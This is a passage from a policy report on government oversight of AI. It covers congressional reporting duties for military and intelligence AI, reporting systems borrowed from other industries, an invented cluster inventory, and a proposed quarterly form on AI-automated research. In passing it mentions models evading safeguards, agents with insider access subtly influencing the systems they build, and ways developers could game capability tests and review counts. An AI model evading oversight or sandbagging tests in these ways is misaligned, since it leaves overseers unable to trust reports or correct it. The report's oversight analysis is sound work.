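| Defense act for 2026, section 1061 | Written notice to Congress within 30 days of each waiver of Directive 3000.09 | In force |
| Same act, section 1533 | A common assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, with briefings to Congress at milestones | In force; assessments due by January 2028 |
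| Same act, section 1535 | A report to Congress on preparing for advanced AI | Due 31 January 2027 |
| Same act, section 6602 | Each intelligence agency tracks how well and how safely its AI works | In force |

Section 1061 is the most useful of these. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, so Congress could publish the main text without having it declassified. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

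Section 1533 leaves gaps in coverage because it counts an AI system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. The mandatory assessments could therefore miss a system that recommends targets to 40 officers, even though they would cover an office chatbot. Under section 6602, which Lawfare describes, tracking safety inside an agency creates records that a committee can see only if it requests them.

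Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 bill would also make covered systems keep records of target-selection data and logic. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House Armed Services Committee has its own program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Negotiators had not finished the bill as of 1 December, and Democrats take over both chambers in January, so any of these provisions could change or be dropped.

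### How oversight fails

Notice to legislators can come late or in a form they can't use. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a classified briefing on a surveillance program but was not allowed to discuss it with his staff. In a handwritten letter to the vice president, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate what he had heard.

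An AI system would be at least as hard to judge from an oral briefing. Legislators would need an aide who had the right clearance and knew what to ask about test results, and few people have both qualifications. The Pentagon is short of such people too. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO found in October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February. GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give reliable rates for the rest, but it is worrying that some officials building these systems didn't know whether they would be monitored.

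Sometimes the agency has no data to hand over. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that an Amnesty International witness told a congressional hearing in September that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended and that the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting. For now, if a law required annual figures on AI-related civilian harm, the military would have to leave them blank or guess.

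Vendors mostly do not report to Congress themselves. The agency does, but the developer may be the first to learn that its model evades safeguards or has become much better at hacking. One Senate bill's definition of what should concern the Pentagon includes such behavior, along with automated research toward more powerful AI. Even under that bill, lawmakers would get the information only if the Pentagon passed it on.

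Responsibility in Congress follows agencies and budgets, while the same commercial model can turn up almost anywhere:

| Use of the model | Committees with the main claim |
|---|---|
| A CIA analyst summarises reports | Intelligence |
| An Air Force unit plans strikes | Armed services |
| The FBI searches intercepted messages | Judiciary and intelligence |
| The Pentagon buys servers to run it | Armed services and appropriations |

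Each committee could see a modest use of AI in its own area, and none would see that four agencies depended on one supplier. A select committee on AI could combine this information, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### What Congress learned about Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is a useful test of existing reporting duties. Anthropic wanted its terms to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. As far as the public record shows, lawmakers learned of the disagreement from the company's statements, officials' replies and the press. Some may have had classified briefings earlier, but there is no public evidence that a required report alerted them.

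It's hard to see which report to Congress would have disclosed the military's use of Claude or the terms of its contract. A contract term is not a waiver of Directive 3000.09, so it wouldn't appear in a report on waivers. Claude is a general-purpose model, so it wouldn't appear in an annual report on approved weapons merely because the military used it. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees of certain sensitive military operations within 48 hours, but it needn't name the software used. If the military reached Claude through Palantir, as the press reported, even a list of prime contractors would have omitted Anthropic.

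NSPM-11 closely fits the dispute and may have been influenced by it. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without government approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that can't do without such a company may grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

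Those waivers would be excellent evidence of dependence, since each one identifies a supplier that the government wanted to drop and couldn't. NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to send them to Congress, but copying the intelligence and defense committees on each waiver would take almost no work.

Lawmakers have mostly responded with letters and bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, and several Democrats introduced bills on military AI around June. Such efforts depend on members staying interested and on the Pentagon answering. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

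### Secret programs that already publish numbers

Since 2007, US law has required the director of national intelligence to disclose how much Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The Pentagon publishes a matching figure for military intelligence. For fiscal year 2024, the figures were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, a total of $106.3 billion, with no breakdown by agency or program.

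The director's office also publishes an annual report on surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The report does not name the targets, but it shows that their number more than tripled, from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

This report also shows how to keep annual figures comparable when the counting method changes. When officials changed how they counted the FBI's searches for information on Americans, so that repeated searches for the same term no longer inflated the figure, they also recalculated the previous year's total, which fell from about 3.4 million to just under 3 million.

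Companies may also publish how many national security orders they receive, in bands such as 0 to 499. A band hides small changes but shows whether a company gets a handful of orders or thousands.

### Three counts for AI

Officials could publish three similar numbers on AI each year, for the intelligence agencies together and for the Defense Department:

1. the number of AI systems in high-impact use on the last day of the fiscal year;
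2. the number of waivers of AI safeguards in force that day, and the number granted during the year;
3. the number of companies that supply the underlying models.

The committees would receive a list of the entries that make up each total, with the program, supplier and reason for any waiver, so their staff could check the totals and pick entries to examine.

The second count needs to include both new waivers and waivers in force because waivers can last for years. If agencies grant 12 two-year waivers in the first year and three more in the second, the number of new waivers falls from 12 to three, while the number in force rises from 12 to 15. Anyone who saw only the number of new waivers would conclude that agencies were becoming stricter.

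Waivers also need sorting by type. A waiver of the review for autonomous weapons, a waiver to keep using a disfavored supplier and a waiver of a testing rule have little in common, so a combined count would be meaningless.

Definitions will cause the most trouble. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which should be easier to define than "high-impact". Agencies could also lower the first count by describing three systems as one. A fixed rule, such as one entry for each model and mission, would help, as would letting an inspector general check a sample. Coverage should include contractors, and another Senate bill on the U.S. Congress record has suitable wording, covering AI used "by, on behalf of, or shared with" the department.

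None of the counts measures scale, so the first total can stay the same while use grows a hundredfold. The committees should also have figures on users and workload, even if those figures stay secret.

### Would totals help an adversary?

Intelligence officials have long argued that even a budget total can be revealing. The CIA disclosed the overall intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998 ($26.6 billion and $26.7 billion), then refused to continue because, it said, a run of figures would give foreign services a benchmark and show them trends. Congress eventually overruled this argument, and in nearly two decades of annual totals since, nobody has publicly pointed to serious harm, although such harm might itself be secret.

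A new program is harder to detect in a budget total than in a count of AI systems, because the total combines thousands of programs. If the intelligence agencies reported 12 high-impact systems one year and 13 the next, an adversary who knew about a recent purchase might guess what the thirteenth was. Reporting the count in ranges or a year late would reduce this risk, and the usual rules for withholding figures on small groups would deal with the worst cases.

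For the Defense Department, the objection is much weaker. GAO has publicly reported that the Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects, and the Pentagon itself publicizes its plan to become an "AI-first" force and has announced agreements with four leading developers. A rival planning for war already has to assume that the American military uses AI widely. It would learn very little about how to defeat any high-impact system from a report that the number of them had risen from 310 to 380.

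The supplier count is more sensitive. If the published number fell from four to one, an adversary would know that hacking or pressuring a single company could disrupt a great deal. But that is also when Congress most needs to know, and NSPM-11 criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". A sensible compromise would be to give the committees the exact number and the share of systems that rely on the largest supplier, and to tell the public only whether the government has at least three suppliers.

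### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so it could compare how all three use AI. The armed forces answer mainly to the House of Commons Defence Committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee's access is narrower in some ways than that of the American committees. It can normally examine operations only after they end, and ministers can withhold sensitive information from it.

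The committee publishes its reports after the prime minister has removed passages that would harm the agencies' work, and it marks many of the gaps with asterisks. For someone building a dataset, a marked gap is more useful than no mention at all, because a sentence such as "The agencies used *** AI systems" shows that someone counted the systems. The government also publishes a combined budget for the three agencies, but it does not regularly publish AI figures comparable to the three proposed here.

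In the European Union, each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them.

Some information remains available because the Act exempts only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. If a French bank and a French intelligence service both use the same commercial model, the developer must still document that model for the AI Office, but the documentation won't show what the intelligence service does with it. A model that a contractor builds and supplies solely for a defense ministry is outside the Act, although the Act would apply if the police later used the system for ordinary law enforcement.

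Any figures on secret uses would therefore have to come from 27 governments, each with its own arrangements for parliamentary oversight. They could agree to count high-impact systems the same way, but the AI Act does not require it.

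## Reporting systems in other industries that could be copied

American agencies have largely worked out how to get many organisations to count the same thing in the same way, with systems covering power plants, hedge funds, banks and chemical emissions. None of these systems would work unchanged for AI, but each has parts worth copying.

| | Power plants: Form EIA-860 | Hedge funds: Form PF | Banks: call report | Factories: Toxics Release Inventory |
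|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Energy Administration Act, 1974 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 |
| Who reports | Plant operators | Investment advisers registered with the SEC | Every insured bank | Facilities in listed industries |
| Threshold | 1 megawatt | $150 million in private funds | None | 10 full-time staff, plus a weight for each chemical |
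| Frequency | Yearly, with monthly updates on changes | Yearly; quarterly for the largest hedge fund advisers | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Identifier | Plant code and generator ID | Fund number | Federal Reserve number | Facility number |
| What the public sees | Almost everything | Totals | Each bank's report | Each site's releases |
| Cost to the reporter | 7.64 or 16 hours a year | Staff time, plus $150 per filing | Staff time and software | About 36 hours per chemical |

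### Power plants: permanent identifiers

During the oil embargo of 1973, the US government depended largely on oil companies for figures on energy supply. The next year, Congress gave federal officials the power to demand these figures. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) now holds that power and uses it to keep an inventory of nearly every American power plant. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) counts more than 6,700 organisations that must file, with over 16,000 existing or proposed plants and 30,000 generators.

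The inventory depends on rules in EIA's instructions for the form. EIA gives each plant a code. The operator chooses an ID for each generator and can't change it later or reuse it for a replacement, so a researcher can follow one machine through sales and name changes. Only the operator files for a jointly owned plant, which prevents double counting, and a separate schedule names the owners.

Status codes distinguish planned generators from operating ones. A proposed generator can be listed as waiting for permits, less than half built, more than half built, or finished but not yet in commercial operation. The operator also gives a planned start date, which stays in the record permanently, and enters any later estimate in a second field. If data centers reported this way, anyone could see how late each one was and which announced sites were not yet under construction.

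EIA emails, phones and writes to operators that don't respond, then contacts their managers, and it can seek penalties of up to $13,273 a day. In the survey covering 2023, 82 of 6,200 operators failed to respond. The form takes an average of 7.64 hours to complete, or 16 for plants that must add environmental data. At the $94.99 an hour that EIA (2025) uses for staff time, that comes to about $730 or $1,520 a year. The estimate in the 1990 edition of the form, which EPA (2026) attached to a letter, was 16.1 hours, so the burden has not grown in 36 years.

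It took longer to get the coverage of electricity reporting right. The downloadable files from EIA (2026) start in 1990 for utilities but only in 1998 for other power producers, and the two groups filed separate forms until 2001. Lawmakers could easily repeat this mistake with AI if they covered developers but left out the cloud companies that own their chips.

EIA publishes nearly all of this, including each plant's coordinates. It keeps only contact details, construction costs and one measure of fuel efficiency confidential. An EIA guide attributes this openness to the industry's "regulatory history". Utilities have had to justify their prices to public commissions for about a century. AI companies have no such history, and would probably fight a form if as much of it were made public.

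### Hedge funds: confidential filings, public totals

Form PF is closer to what AI companies might accept. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered regulators to collect data on private funds, including their borrowing, trading positions and exposure to other firms. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, adopted the form in 2011. They keep each filing confidential, but SEC staff publish quarterly totals.

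The first of those totals came out in October 2015, more than five years after the law. They still come out late. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 includes filings made as late as 13 November that year, seven and a half months after the quarter ended. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, a similar report on AI with the same lag would show the largest data center at roughly half the size of the current largest.

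Most claims about the form's value come from the agency that runs it, though there is some outside evidence. The SEC (2025) told Congress that the data help staff identify trends, test assertions about private funds and frame policy. In *The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think*, Barth, Joenväärä and colleagues (2020) used the confidential filings to estimate the industry's worldwide net assets at $5.2 trillion or more in 2016, about 40 percent above the highest earlier estimate. Commercial databases had missed many funds because listing is voluntary. Estimates of AI compute based on company announcements could have a similar gap.

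The form's future is less certain. The two agencies rewrote it in 2024, then repeatedly postponed the new version. In April 2026 they proposed raising the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) estimates that this would exempt almost half of the advisers from filing, while the data would still cover over 90 percent of the assets. The threshold for large hedge fund advisers, who report quarterly, would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Almost two-thirds of them would leave that group, but the quarterly reports would still cover over 80 percent of hedge fund assets. SEC staff were still meeting industry groups about the proposal in October.

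These estimates are encouraging for AI, where ownership is even more concentrated, because a high threshold could exempt small companies without losing much of the total. If the threshold were raised later, figures should be reported under both the old and new thresholds for a time, as with the 2024 cluster rule.

### Banks: definitions that software can check

Every insured American bank files a call report each quarter. According to BankRegReports' *How to Read a Bank Call Report, Schedule by Schedule*, about 4,350 banks file one, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. The name comes from nineteenth-century examiners, who called on banks and demanded a statement on the spot.

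A data dictionary keeps the reports comparable by defining every item. In the Federal Reserve's dictionary, code RCFD2170 means a bank's total assets including its foreign offices, while RCON2170 covers only its domestic offices. The bank regulators' shared database also records which items are valid in each quarter, according to *Data Access, Editing, and Management*, a page by the FFIEC, the council that coordinates the regulators. Researchers can therefore see when a definition changed.

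Since October 2005, software has checked the reports before banks send them. It might test whether assets equal liabilities plus owners' equity. The regulators publish the tests, and a bank must resolve every failure before the database accepts its report. XBRL US, which promotes the data format the banks use, claims that the change made regulators' staff 10 to 33 percent more productive and that the public got data weeks sooner. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but at least some improvement is plausible.

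Similar checks would suit AI reporting. A cluster of 80,000 chips can supply at most about 175 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter (80,000 × 24 × 91), so the form could reject anything higher. This check could not catch a company that invented a plausible figure.

Bank groups with at least $100 billion in assets file a systemic-risk report, form FR Y-15, which measures their size, complexity and links to other institutions. The Federal Reserve publishes each group's answers and uses them to decide how much extra capital the largest ones need. Its economists have found that these banks shrink their derivatives holdings in the fourth quarter, just before the year-end figures that determine the requirement are taken. An AI company could similarly move work off a cluster for one day to lower the figure it reports, so an AI form should require quarterly averages for any figure that can change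 quickly.

### Factories: public figures that companies estimate

In 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Americans began asking what the factories near them released, and in October 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. The first reports were due on 1 July 1988, less than two years later, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's timeline of the program (EPA 2015). More than 19,000 facilities sent over 74,000 reports, one for each chemical. The agency released the data in 1989, so the inventory produced a public series in about half the time Form PF took.

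The Toxics Release Inventory got under way quickly, partly because it required little new measurement. Facilities without monitoring data may use reasonable estimates, which makes most of the later results hard to interpret. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a dozen years, but it is unclear whether factories polluted less or only reported less.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) examined the 40 companies whose share prices fell most when the first data came out. These companies later reported larger emissions cuts than others in their industries. This suggests that publicity worked, but the figures came from the companies themselves, so the cuts may reflect more favorable estimates rather than lower emissions.

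De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. The large drops in emissions that companies reported did not always match the readings. They also checked first digits, because in many natural sets of numbers 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some companies hadn't estimated those two carefully or honestly.

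The threshold caused a different problem. A factory that uses slightly less of a chemical may fall below it and stop reporting, so its remaining releases disappear from the total. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

Publicity probably reduced emissions, though by less than the fall in reported totals. The more useful finding for a tracker is that reported figures can change a lot for reasons unrelated to what they measure. An AI law could reduce the threshold problem by requiring a company to keep reporting for several years after it falls below the reporting threshold. It could also give officials an independent measure, such as metered electricity use, to check the company's figures.

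Changes in reporting rules also change the totals. When EPA added metal mines, power stations and other industries to the Toxics Release Inventory for 1998, reported releases more than doubled. EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* plots such rule changes alongside the totals, and any published series on AI should too.

### Where AI is different

A reporting system for frontier AI would cover very few companies. EIA can tolerate 82 operators out of 6,200 failing to respond, because most are small and it can estimate their answers. If one of 15 cluster owners failed to respond, that company might hold a fifth of the chips, and no statistical model could estimate the missing data. An official can phone 15 companies in a day, but having so few makes it much harder to publish totals without revealing individual companies' figures.

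An agency probably couldn't avoid paperwork clearance by surveying only nine chip owners. Federal agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they put identical questions to ten or more people, as the Maine Attorney General (2026) and other states noted in comments on a new EIA survey. The rules presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten. Emergency clearance is quicker. EIA used it in 2026 for that survey, which has 56 respondents and takes each of them five hours, according to an EIA notice. But the approval lasted only until the end of August, and EIA had to seek a longer one.

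Units of computing capacity also change quickly. A megawatt of generating capacity means the same thing now as in 1990, while an H100-equivalent depends on a chip that will soon be obsolete and on the precision of the arithmetic. The safest approach is for companies to report the chip model and the number of chips, and for the agency to convert these using a published table. If the agency later chooses a different unit, it can recalculate every earlier year, which it couldn't do if companies had reported only converted totals.

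No physical measure captures what the chips accomplish. EIA handles a milder version of this problem with two forms. One records what each plant could generate and supplies the list of plants for the other, Form EIA-923, which records what each plant did generate. AI reporting could also use two forms, one for an inventory of hardware and one for its use, with the same cluster codes on both. Chip-hours would be the closest equivalent to a meter reading, but they would not distinguish useful research from failed experiments.

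The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) is a statistical office, and by law no other official has to approve its data or forecasts. That independence would be worth copying, since governments and companies may dislike the figures. However, EIA must give company data to other federal agencies that request them for official use, and those agencies may use the data for law enforcement. This seems acceptable for an inventory of buildings and chips, but companies may need a stronger promise of confidentiality before they write frankly about their unreleased models.

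### A one-page cluster inventory

The inventory below follows the power-plant form and adds tenants, which power plants don't have. Each cluster would be one row, shown here as a column to fit the page. The example covers the last quarter of 2027, and its companies and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Site code | 0417 | Assigned by the agency; stays the same after a sale |
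| Cluster ID | 2A | Never changes, and no later cluster can reuse it |
| Location | Ohio, with coordinates | The site, not the head office |
| Operator | Northfield Compute | Only the operator files |
| Owner of the chips | Northfield Leasing I, 100% | Includes the parent company, if any |
| Tenants | Developer A, 75%; Developer B, 25% | Average share of the chips over the quarter |
| Earliest end of lease | A: March 2029; B: on 90 days' notice | Earliest date on which the owner could take the chips back |
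| Chips | 80,000 Nvidia B200 | Model and number, never a converted total |
| Rated speed | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second | Calculated by the agency, at 16 bits |
| Network | All chips can join one training run | If not, one row for each part that can |
| Power | 160 megawatts | Highest metered draw in the quarter |
| Status | Operating | One code from a fixed list, from planned to retired |
| First planned start | March 2027 | Never changes |
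| Actual start | August 2027 | Current estimate until the cluster opens |
| Version | Preliminary, filed 28 January 2028 | The agency keeps every version |

The row shows a cluster that opened five months late. The company that owns it uses none of it, so a list of owners would not show the two developers that do. Developer A has 60,000 of the chips, which can perform 1.35 × 10^20 operations per second, enough on their own to exceed the threshold in the 2024 federal proposal. Developer B has 20,000 and could lose them within three months.

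If Northfield replaced the chips with a faster model in 2029, it would mark cluster 2A as retired and open 2B at the same site. If it could reuse the old ID, the record would appear to show the same machines getting faster.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) releases an early version of its power plant data in June and the final version in September, and it posts dated notices when it corrects a file. An AI inventory could likewise publish preliminary figures within weeks and revise them later, as long as users could still download the old version and see what had changed.

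The form should go out quarterly, because a yearly one would miss too much. Suppose 15 companies each report on ten clusters, and each row takes as long as EIA's basic form:

15 × 10 × 4 × 7.64 hours ≈ 4,600 hours a year

At EIA's hourly rate, this would cost the whole industry about $435,000, less than 2 percent of the $23.9 million EIA estimates for its ten electricity surveys. The cost would probably be lower after the first filing, because an AI form could come with rarely changing answers already filled in, as EIA's forms do.

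The Bureau of Industry and Security could send out such a form under the Defense Production Act for as long as the Act's information-gathering powers last. The Energy Information Administration has more suitable practices, but the 1974 law it works under concerns energy, so it would probably need new authority from Congress to ask who rents the chips.

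## Drafting a duty to report internal use

A cluster inventory would show which developers have which chips, but not what their unreleased models do on them. Sarma and colleagues name three quantities that no developer reports systematically: the share of research that AI systems have automated, the amount of compute used for experiments that AI systems direct, and how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI-generated ideas. Companies volunteer some figures, but each company chooses which ones to publish.

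### What companies volunteer

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Google instead reports the share of its new code that AI writes. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that this share was more than a quarter and that engineers review and accept the code.

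These two figures measure different things. Google's covers code for the whole company, including products like Gmail, while Anthropic's covers AI research, much of which isn't code. An AI could write all of a developer's code and lead none of its research, if staff designed every experiment. Deciding who "leads" a piece of work also takes judgement, and Anthropic had its own models make the ratings.

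Even Anthropic's figures for code are hard to compare over time. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the company's securities filings put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at 90 percent for September. If a contribution is not the same as merged code, part of the increase may come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

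Better figures would help with a disagreement described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers see the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, while others see ordinary tools in work that people still direct. A high share of AI-written code is consistent with both views. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that companies hold the evidence that could settle the matter and have reasons to keep it private.

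### Six items for a quarterly form

| Item | Unit | Period | How a company could game it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | One row per model, with the date of first use | Every model used in the quarter | Call early research use "testing" | Medium: reveals unreleased models |
| Compute by purpose | Chip-hours, by type of chip | Quarterly total | Credit staff with experiments that AI designed | High: reveals research priorities |
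| Agents and their permissions | Agents running at once | Quarterly average and peak | Count a team of agents as one | High: shows attackers what to aim for |
| Work without human review | Tasks, and staff hours spent on review | Quarterly total | Have staff approve trivial tasks by the thousand | Medium: reveals weak supervision |
| Unreleased capability results | Scores on tests the regulator names | Best score in the quarter | Give the model too little compute during the test | High: shows rivals who is ahead |
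| Who can authorise use | Job titles, and the fewest people who can approve | Last day of the quarter | Name a committee that leaves decisions to one member | Low for titles, high for names |

Each item needs a rule that makes it harder to game. A model's date of first use should be the first day it is used for anything other than testing the model itself. Versions from the same pre-training run should share one row, as they do under the EU's rules, so that renaming a model doesn't start a new record.

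For compute, it is difficult to separate experiments that people direct from those that AI systems direct. If a researcher tells an agent to make training cheaper and the agent runs 500 experiments, the researcher chose the goal but not the experiments. The form should tell the company to count all 500 as AI-directed unless an employee approved each design.

The count of agents should include every agent that another agent starts. The agents' permissions probably matter more than their number, because research agents have insider access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

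ARI would test human review partly by asking whether supervisors get too many outputs too quickly to assess each one properly. A review rate alone can't show this, because it counts a single click the same as an hour's work, so the form also includes staff hours. AI-directed experiments should have their own line. Otherwise, a company that reviewed 900 spelling fixes and none of 100 experiments could report a review rate of 90 percent.

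Capability tests and their compute limits should stay the same from quarter to quarter. When models begin to score near 100 percent, the regulator should introduce new tests and run them alongside the old ones for a few quarters.

The question about authority is meant to show how power is distributed within the company. If one executive can set tens of thousands of agents to work without anyone else's agreement, outsiders have reason to want to know. Developers already have some of this information. For example, Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs.

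The form leaves out one of the three missing quantities, the gains from AI's ideas. To measure these, a company would have to know how its research would have gone without AI, which no log records. ARI accepts companies' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI replaced, only as a supplement to measures an auditor can check. That seems right for now, although METR, an independent evaluator, has attempted such an estimate for Anthropic.

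### A fictional quarter

Developer A, the main tenant in the cluster inventory, rents 60,000 B200 chips. In the last quarter of 2027, which has 92 days, they can supply at most:

60,000 × 24 × 92 ≈ 132.5 million chip-hours

If Developer A has no other chips, its form might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model M7 | First used 2 March 2027; released in May |
| Model M8 | First used 4 October 2027; unreleased |
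| Compute: training new models | 50.0 million chip-hours |
| Compute: experiments that staff approved one by one | 22.0 million |
| Compute: experiments that AI systems directed | 14.0 million |
| Compute: running agents and other internal use | 12.0 million |
| Compute: serving customers | 24.0 million |
| Compute: idle or under repair | 10.5 million |
| Agents running at once | 18,000 on average; 42,000 at peak |
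| Average number with each permission (some have several) | Change training code: 6,000; launch experiments: 3,000; reach the internet: 1,200; copy model weights: 0 |
| Tasks agents finished | 9.6 million |
| AI-directed experiments included in those tasks | 52,000, of which staff reviewed 2,600 |
| Tasks staff reviewed before anyone used the result | 480,000, in 40,000 staff hours |
| Best score on the regulator's research tasks | M8: 61%; M7: 44% |
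| Who can authorise a new internal use | Head of research, alone |

The compute lines add up to the full 132.5 million chip-hours because the form also counts idle time.

AI-directed experiments took 39 percent of the compute for experiments, or 11 percent of all compute. A company could publish the first percentage to impress investors or the second to seem cautious. Companies must therefore report chip-hours on the form, so that readers can calculate either percentage.

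Staff reviewed 5 percent of the tasks and spent an average of five minutes on each (40,000 hours ÷ 480,000), although the average task took an agent about four hours. Developer A could truthfully say that people reviewed nearly half a million AI tasks, but an official would still have good reason to ask how carefully they did it.

If Developer A files on 28 January 2028, officials would learn about M8 almost four months after staff started using it. ARI would add a second kind of filing, due within four business days of a material change in research automation. If the rules counted a much stronger model as such a change, officials would learn about M8 by 8 October.

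### Which proposals would require these figures

Congress has a bill before it and several proposals from outside. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). ARI published its blueprint in August, and in October DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) covered an ARI framework with the same aim. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

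| Proposal | Who must report | What they report about internal use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10^26 operations with, over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
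| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, under the framework behind it | Serious incidents; outside evaluators also review the developer | Commerce Department |
| ARI's blueprint | Developers above 10^26 operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Quarterly figures on research automation, and notice of material changes | Federal regulator; the public gets a yearly aggregate report |
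| Amodei's essay | Frontier developers | Risk assessments before internal use | Evaluators or regulators |

ARI's blueprint comes closest to the form. It would require companies to report the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of outputs that people examine, which covers the second item and much of the fourth. The law would fix broad categories and let the regulator set the detailed measures, so the regulator could probably add counts of agents. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. Without that protection, a company that expects punishment for a low review rate would have a reason to redefine "review".

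The FRONTIER Act would require none of the six items. Its sentence on internal use closely follows the state laws, and the summary need not contain a number. The Commerce Department might be able to get the numbers through a separate report. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an outside assessment at least every six months, and after each one they would send Commerce a report. A new under secretary could require further information in that report by regulation, and could try to include all six items. However, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", so a company that objected might win in court.

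The bill would also let the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, while ARI would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold as compute becomes a worse guide to capability.

A law on internal use should not depend on revenue, because a laboratory with no customers can use all its compute internally. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would not require the quarterly summary from a laboratory without revenue. The spending tests in ARI's proposal and Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory if it spent enough.

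Anthropic's draft would make developers publish safety plans and reports on new models, but Baker Botts mentions no requirement to report regular figures on research automation. The framework behind the draft, which Anthropic published in June, goes further in some respects. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework applies from 10^25 operations and requires a risk report at least every six months, and Amodei called for mandatory tests of automated research alongside it.

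Amodei's November essay suggests that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports. To enforce a wait, a regulator would have to know when training ended and when the model was first used to develop a successor, so those dates would be hard to leave out of a reporting duty. But the rule would also give companies a reason to misstate them. A developer could start the waiting period early by declaring training finished while it was still fine-tuning the model.

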